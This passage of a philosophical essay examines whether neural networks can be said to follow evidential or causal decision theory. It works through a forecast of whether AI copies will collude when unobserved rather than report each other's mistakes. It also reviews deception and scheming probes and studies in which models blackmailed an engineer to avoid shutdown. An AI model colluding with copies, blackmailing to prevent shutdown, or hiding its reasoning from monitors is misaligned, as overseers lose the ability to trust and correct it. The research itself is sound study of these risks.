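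If the agent is perfect, this method recovers all the causal links and probabilities that bear on the agent's utility, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the errors grow in proportion to its shortfall, and the method may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for all of these changes.

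The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to do well under interventions on every variable in the environment and under mixtures of these interventions, though it is allowed to know which one has taken place. The observer has to know the agent's utilities. Richens and Everitt also assumed that the agent's decisions don't affect its environment, as when it only makes predictions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this last assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, so the result also covers agents such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products.

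This does not contradict the limits that Bellot and colleagues found, because they start from far less data. An observer who has seen the medical AI treat patients with every kind of imposed blood pressure can recover its causal model, but by then she has already seen the choice she wanted to forecast. The theorem doesn't help much with predictors either. Richens and Everitt note that adding new variables to an environment isn't naturally described as an intervention, and a predictor that was absent in training is a new variable.

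### From many goals to a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the agent's goals instead. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. A researcher has the robot choose, with its first action, either "more than k" or "at most k", and then push the door 100 times. The robot achieves its goal if the number of times the door opens matches its choice. A capable robot picks whichever is more likely, so if it picks "more than k" for low values of k and switches at about 30, the researcher can infer that the door opens roughly 30% of the time.

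Their theorem gives a limit on the error of such estimates. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, n the number of successive subgoals that the agent can handle, and δ the largest proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. The estimate of P is then wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For instance, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.079 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals and 0.025 for one that can handle 1,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a similar method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

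The theorem applies to agents that can see the whole state of a finite, unchanging environment, can get from any state to any other, and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and choose partly at random, as long as they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. An agent that achieved only half could flip a coin between the two ways of reaching each goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that agents do well on average, not on every goal.

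Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Newcomb's problem is a single choice with an immediate payoff, so it is closer to this case than to a long series of pushes at a door.

### Do these theorems support realism?

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* is about an agent's choices, although the title sounds realist. Richens and colleagues explain that it establishes that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, meaning the way it maps situations and goals to actions, but not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Their method recovers probabilities from the agent's choices alone, so it would recover the same probabilities from an enormous lookup table that made the same choices.

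Interpretationists can welcome this more readily than realists can. Preferences alone often fail to fix an agent's credences, as Zynda's example showed, but here competent behaviour fixes a world model to within a known error. However, this model describes how the environment really works, and the method recovers it because a competent agent's choices have to match the facts. To recover the agent's own view of the world, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent already has a world model and acts almost optimally by that model's standards. That assumption would beg the question against anyone who doubts that the network has a world model.

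Cifuentes gives a further reason for caution, which is that the best agent in the extended proof can reach its goals by moving at random after its first step. It only has to understand the arithmetic that determines which of the two ways is more likely to succeed. It might even reach a goal without noticing, because the goals concern the real states, which may all look alike to it. Such an agent doesn't need anything like a map to consult as it goes along.

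Nayebi comes closer to describing an agent's internals. If two histories call for opposite bets, both with high confidence, an agent whose memory is the same after both must often lose at least one of those bets, so an agent that rarely loses must have a different memory after each. This rules out some simple mechanisms. But "memory" here means any summary of the past on which the agent's choices depend, so a table with an entry for every possible history would qualify.

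Nayebi also shows that what we can infer from an agent's behaviour depends on the tasks it is given. An agent that bets at even odds on whether a door will open makes the same bet whether it gives this a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. A researcher can tell these apart by offering the agent choices between betting on the door and entering lotteries with different chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05. The agent need not internally make any distinction that no task tests.

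None of these theorems recovers the agent's decision rule. The probabilities Nayebi recovers count as causal only if choosing an action amounts to intervening on it, an assumption that in effect excludes predictors and copies. Richens and Everitt measure how well an agent does by the expected utility of intervening on its decision, so they too are working with cases where CDT and EDT agree. Learning a causal model doesn't commit an agent to CDT, because a causal model also supplies the ordinary conditional probabilities that EDT uses. A network could therefore meet the conditions of all these theorems, have an accurate causal model of its environment, and still take one box when it faces a predictor.

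## What turns on the choice of view when a situation has no precedent?

Someone may have to predict a network's next choice even when its past choices don't settle the matter. She then needs a reason to trust one description of the network over others that fit the same record. Realists think they have one, because a description that matches the process inside the network should keep working in new situations, while a description that only fits the past choices may fail when circumstances change.

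### Matching the choices and matching the process

Dietrich and List borrow two terms from Peter Wakker, who took them from the philosopher Rom Harré. A paramorphic model describes the choices correctly, but its steps don't correspond to the process that produces them. In a homeomorphic model, the steps also correspond to that process.

Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest shows why this could matter. The description "she takes the second-largest apple" fits both of her choices at dinner, but Sen adds that at home she prefers larger apples to smaller ones, so the description wrongly predicts what she would take there. A model in which she wants a large apple and also wants to be polite can explain the difference, since at home there is nobody to be polite to.

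Wakker thinks a paramorphic model is good enough for predicting only a limited range of choices, fixed in advance. Homeomorphic models, whose concepts match real processes, are better when the concepts may be needed for purposes nobody has thought of yet. Wakker thinks this partly because economists have begun to use introspection and brain imaging, and concepts that match real processes should connect more easily with such data. Whether homeomorphic models also predict choices better in strange circumstances is a separate, empirical question.

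*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Network C, which compares the predictor's accuracy with a threshold, illustrates the difference. Someone who thinks it works out the expected value of each option will correctly predict all its choices in Newcomb's problem but be wrong about the process. The error shows only when the network is given a problem like the smoking lesion. That person would expect it to abstain, as EDT recommends, but the network has no threshold for that problem and might do anything.

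Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a particular range of inputs, so an explanation could match every step a network takes on familiar questions and still miss a process that runs only on unfamiliar ones. For example, a network might calculate as EDT prescribes whenever the prompt states the predictor's accuracy, and otherwise repeat the most common opinion. A homeomorphic model of the network's behaviour on familiar questions therefore helps with new ones only if the network uses the same process on them.

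### The cat and the living room

Interpretationists can reply that descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires are unusually easy to adapt when circumstances change. In Dietrich and List's example, a hungry cat comes into the kitchen for food. If the owner lets the cat see or smell food in the living room, we have to change only one of the beliefs we attribute to it to predict that it will go there instead. To adapt an explanation in terms of the cat's neurons, we would have to trace the effects of the new sight or smell through its brain to its muscles, which nobody can do.

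Dietrich and List, who are realists, aimed the example at economists who hope to replace psychology with neuroscience, so it doesn't favour interpretationism over realism. It does suggest that a useful homeomorphic model of a network will describe credences, utilities and the rule that combines them, and leave out most of the detail about weights, but a realist can easily accept that.

A description that is easy to adjust can still be wrong. A cat that had only learned to run to the kitchen at six o'clock would run there even if it smelled food in the living room. We trust the usual description, that cats go where they expect food, because we have seen them find it in many different places. Nobody has that much experience of how language models treat their copies when the stakes are high and no human is watching.

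### A forecast about copies

Suppose a company runs many copies of a network, and each copy will soon face a prisoner's dilemma with the others. Nobody will find out what any copy chose. The company relies on the copies to report one another's mistakes, so it would rather they didn't cooperate. The network has cooperated with its copies in every test, but the researchers could always see the results.

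The network may have cooperated because it evaluates its options evidentially, in which case it will probably cooperate again. It may instead evaluate them causally and value its reputation, which gave it a reason to cooperate only while someone was watching. Or it may cooperate whenever the prompt contains phrases such as "identical copy", which the new prompt might not include.

A researcher gives these explanations weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She also has a test of the network's internals, which is positive if the network assigns a higher probability to a copy cooperating when it considers cooperating than when it considers defecting. The numbers are invented, and no published study appears to have run such a test on a language model.

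| Explanation | Weight | Chance of cooperation | Chance of a positive test | Weight after a positive test | Weight after a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates evidentially | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Evaluates causally and values its reputation | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Follows a verbal cue | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Before the test, her forecast is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.59, or a 59% chance that the network will cooperate. The chance of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.47. Her forecast after the test is:

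- Positive result: (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.5) / 0.47 ≈ 0.85
- Negative result: (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.5) / 0.53 ≈ 0.36

More tests with researchers watching would not have improved the forecast. If all three explanations make cooperation equally likely in those tests, the forecast would stay at 59% after another hundred cooperative choices.

The calculation assumes that one of the three explanations is correct, but in a situation without precedent an unknown process might take over. Suppose the researcher reserves a weight of 0.2 for "something else", scales the other weights down to make room, and assumes that this unknown process gives a 50% chance of cooperation and a 50% chance of a positive test. Her initial forecast falls only from 59% to 57%. But a positive result now raises it only to 78%, and a negative one lowers it to 38%.

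### The same update without realism

The researcher sounds like a realist, since her explanations are about how the network evaluates its options. An interpretationist can make the same update if she counts all the network's dispositions (what it would do in any situation), not only its observed choices.

A vase can be fragile even if nobody has ever dropped it, and an engineer can find this out by examining the structure of the glass. The structure is her evidence, but the vase counts as fragile because it would break if dropped. Likewise, the interpretationist can read "evaluates evidentially" in the table as "would choose as EDT recommends, whether or not anyone is watching". If networks with a positive test usually have that disposition, a positive result should raise the interpretationist's confidence as much as the realist's, so her forecast is also 85%.

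An interpretationist who counted only observed choices would be in a worse position. All three descriptions fit those choices, so on her view either there is no fact about which one is true, or the simplest one is true whatever the test result. She could still raise her forecast from 59% to 85% after the test, but her opinion about the network's decision theory would stay the same, and her forecast would not depend on which theory she ascribed to the network.

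A realist might object that the more generous interpretationist is relying on a realist's explanation: the network will go on cooperating in private because of the way it evaluates its options, so we should care about the process. The interpretationist can agree that dispositions have causes, but she denies that the cause must resemble EDT's formula before we may call the network evidential. For a forecast about Newcomb's problem, for example, it doesn't matter whether we have network A or network C.

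The forecast depends far more on how reliable the internal test is. The figures of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 describe a fairly reliable test, but real internal tests have a mixed record.

### Have internal findings predicted new behaviour?

The most encouraging evidence is from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether knowing how a model solves a task on familiar inputs helps predict whether it will get unfamiliar ones right. In one of their five tasks, the model has to judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. On familiar questions, researchers can locate activations that carry intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower bound, and that affect the answer.

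Huang and colleagues then made the inputs less familiar without changing the task, for example by writing the prices in lira instead of dollars. In a task about people's names, they changed the language the names came from. The models made more mistakes on the new inputs, and the researchers wanted to tell which answers were wrong.

Their best method takes the activations that carry the intermediate result for the new question and copies them into the model while it works on various familiar questions. If the model keeps giving the answer it gave to the new question, whatever else the familiar questions contain, that answer probably came from the model's usual process and is more likely to be correct. If not, something else probably produced the answer. Another method checks how clearly the activations fall on one side of the boundary between, say, "above the lower bound" and "not above it".

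Huang and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On familiar inputs, their methods did about as well as the model's confidence in its answer, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, they did significantly better than both confidence and probes trained without regard to what the activations do. The copying method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Wakker would have expected roughly this result, because matching the process helped most where the inputs had changed.

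It still falls short of a forecast about what the copies will do. The tasks had right answers, and researchers already had an account of how the models solved them. The copying method also needs the model's answer to the new question, so it can only be applied after the model has answered. Someone who has the exact prompt can run the model to see what it will choose. But the company doesn't know exactly what the copies will read, or whether they would behave the same way in a rehearsal.

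Probes for deception provide a harsher test of whether internal findings carry over to new settings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes fail notably even in straightforward cases, sometimes because they respond to an accidental feature of the text and sometimes because they flag honest answers. A single probe meant to catch every kind of deception improved the usual score by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. The choice of instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. A probe for "evidential evaluation" trained on Newcomb's problem might likewise detect talk of predictors and miss the same calculation in a problem about copies.

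A test can also have a good average score but miss many cases when false alarms are kept rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification scored 0.979 out of 1 on records of agents using tools. It caught 56.8% of falsification cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of harmless steps, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

If the copy test were that strict, it might come out positive for 19% of evidential networks and 1% of the others. A positive result would then raise the researcher's forecast from 59% to 91%, but she would get one only about 10% of the time. Otherwise her forecast would fall only slightly, to 55%.

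The agents in those records were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. GLM has no access to Gemini's internals, so whatever the probe picked up must have been in the text. The result may be useful for monitoring, but it gives a realist no evidence about the process inside Gemini. Larger probes with more training data seem to generalize better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that such probes detected scheming by agents in settings very unlike their training examples, though false alarms remained a problem.

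These studies justify some confidence in internal tests, but not a figure of 0.8 for an untried test. A researcher could estimate the figure by training small networks to follow each of the three explanations in the table and counting how often her test came out positive for each. She would then have to assume that a large model trained in the ordinary way does the same calculation in a similar form.

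### When the forecast fails

Suppose the test is positive, the researcher forecasts an 85% chance of cooperation, and the copies defect. Defection was unlikely for an evidential network, so the weight on the evidential explanation falls from 0.85 to 0.29, and the weight on the causal explanation rises to 0.42. Realists and interpretationists can both do this calculation, but they may disagree about what would show that the network was never evidential.

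Suppose the researcher later examines the activations and finds that the network did evaluate its options evidentially, but had come to doubt that the other copies still shared its weights. At that level of doubt, EDT recommended defection. A realist will say that the ascription of EDT was true all along and that the researcher was mistaken about the network's beliefs. An interpretationist can say the same, provided the doubt also explains other choices the network makes.

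Suppose the evidential calculation runs only when the prompt mentions an observer, and a simpler habit of defecting takes over otherwise. The realist can say that the network followed EDT in the tests, because an evidential process produced those choices, and stopped when the habit took over. An interpretationist who counts all dispositions has to say that the network was never evidential without qualification, even while it was passing the tests, because it would always have defected when no observer was mentioned. On this view, the network was disposed all along to choose as EDT recommends when the prompt mentioned an observer.

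For many purposes the two views differ only in wording, since realists and interpretationists agree that the network cooperates in public and defects in private. But the choice of view affects how people should report their findings. For an interpretationist, "this network is evidential" is partly a claim about untested situations, so a developer who says it without specifying which situations it covers is predicting how the network will behave in new ones. If the realist is right, the developer may be describing only a process found inside the network, and readers need to ask separately whether that process will run in other situations.

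### Retraining and argument

The company might try to change the network before it runs the copies. The result would then depend on how the network makes its choices, which its present choices may not reveal. An enormous table that lists network A's choice for every possible prompt has exactly the same dispositions as network A. But if someone trains both to defect in one new game, the table may change in a single entry, while network A may change how it evaluates options everywhere.

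An interpretationist who describes only a network's current choices has no basis for predicting how retraining would change it. She can make that prediction if she also describes how the network is disposed to change under training, but then two systems that now make all the same choices could have different decision theories. A realist already expects this difference, because the two systems work differently inside. This is probably the best practical argument for realism, although it is also a reason to examine internal processes whichever view one holds.

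Most of the available evidence on how far training carries over is about ethics. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's models sometimes misbehaved, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to prevent this through training. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its choice in terms of its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

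Training on dilemmas so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas, and the model also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Training on documents about the principles in that document and on stories of well-behaved AIs also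 cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone. But they measured behaviour, and they acknowledge that they can't fully explain why some of their methods work, so their results don't establish that the advice changed the process behind the choices while the close imitations changed only the choices. Cues in the scenario clearly mattered too, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on whether it took itself to be the character that Anthropic had trained.

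Other reports from Anthropic differ on how well alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it tends to generalize poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more optimistic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, for which they had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

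These findings are compatible, because the agents' methods were still tested for the kind of failure they were meant to fix. The company's equivalent would be to train the copies to defect in one set of games and find that they also defect in another. That would be good news, but it would not show what the copies do in a game that doesn't look like a game. The experiment on Kimi suggests that the effects of training may spread to unexpected places but leave most answers unchanged.

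Unlike retraining, an argument reaches the network as text in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. How a network responds to an argument is therefore one of its present dispositions, and both views can cover it. Suppose the company points out to the copies that nothing one of them does can affect the others. A network that evaluates evidentially and already knew this should go on cooperating. One that cooperates because it cares about its reputation would need to be told that nobody is watching before it stopped. A network that follows verbal cues might change its choice after any message that contained the right phrase, even one with no argument in it.

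### Which evidence is worth collecting

A researcher can study both choices and activations under either view. She can estimate how far any test is likely to move her forecast. In the example, the internal test moves it by an average of about 25 percentage points, up or down.

She could instead rehearse the situation with copies of the network that believe nobody is watching. If they did believe this, she would learn nearly as much from the rehearsal as from the event. But a network that values its reputation may suspect a test. Suppose that it therefore cooperates in half of the rehearsals, that a network following cues does the same, and that one that follows evidential decision theory still cooperates in 95% of them. Cooperation in a rehearsal then raises the forecast of cooperation from 59% to 70%, and defection lowers it to 30%. On average, a rehearsal moves the forecast by about 16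 points. If it costs a tenth as much as the internal test, it may well be the better test to run first. If both tests point towards cooperation, and their errors are independent, the forecast is about 90%.

A realist also has a reason to keep investigating after the forecast has stopped changing. Two processes might lead to the same choice in the company's situation, but only one of them might count as EDT, so she would still like to know which one the network uses. An interpretationist can stop once the forecast is stable, unless the difference between the processes would affect what the network does in some other situation or after further training.

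Laboratories have been moving towards more practical questions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on problems that matter for safety. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding its cause.

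A model's written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a copy decided whether to cooperate without writing out its reasoning, researchers would have only its choice and its activations to study. If they can't observe that choice in advance, even a convinced interpretationist has to examine the activations.
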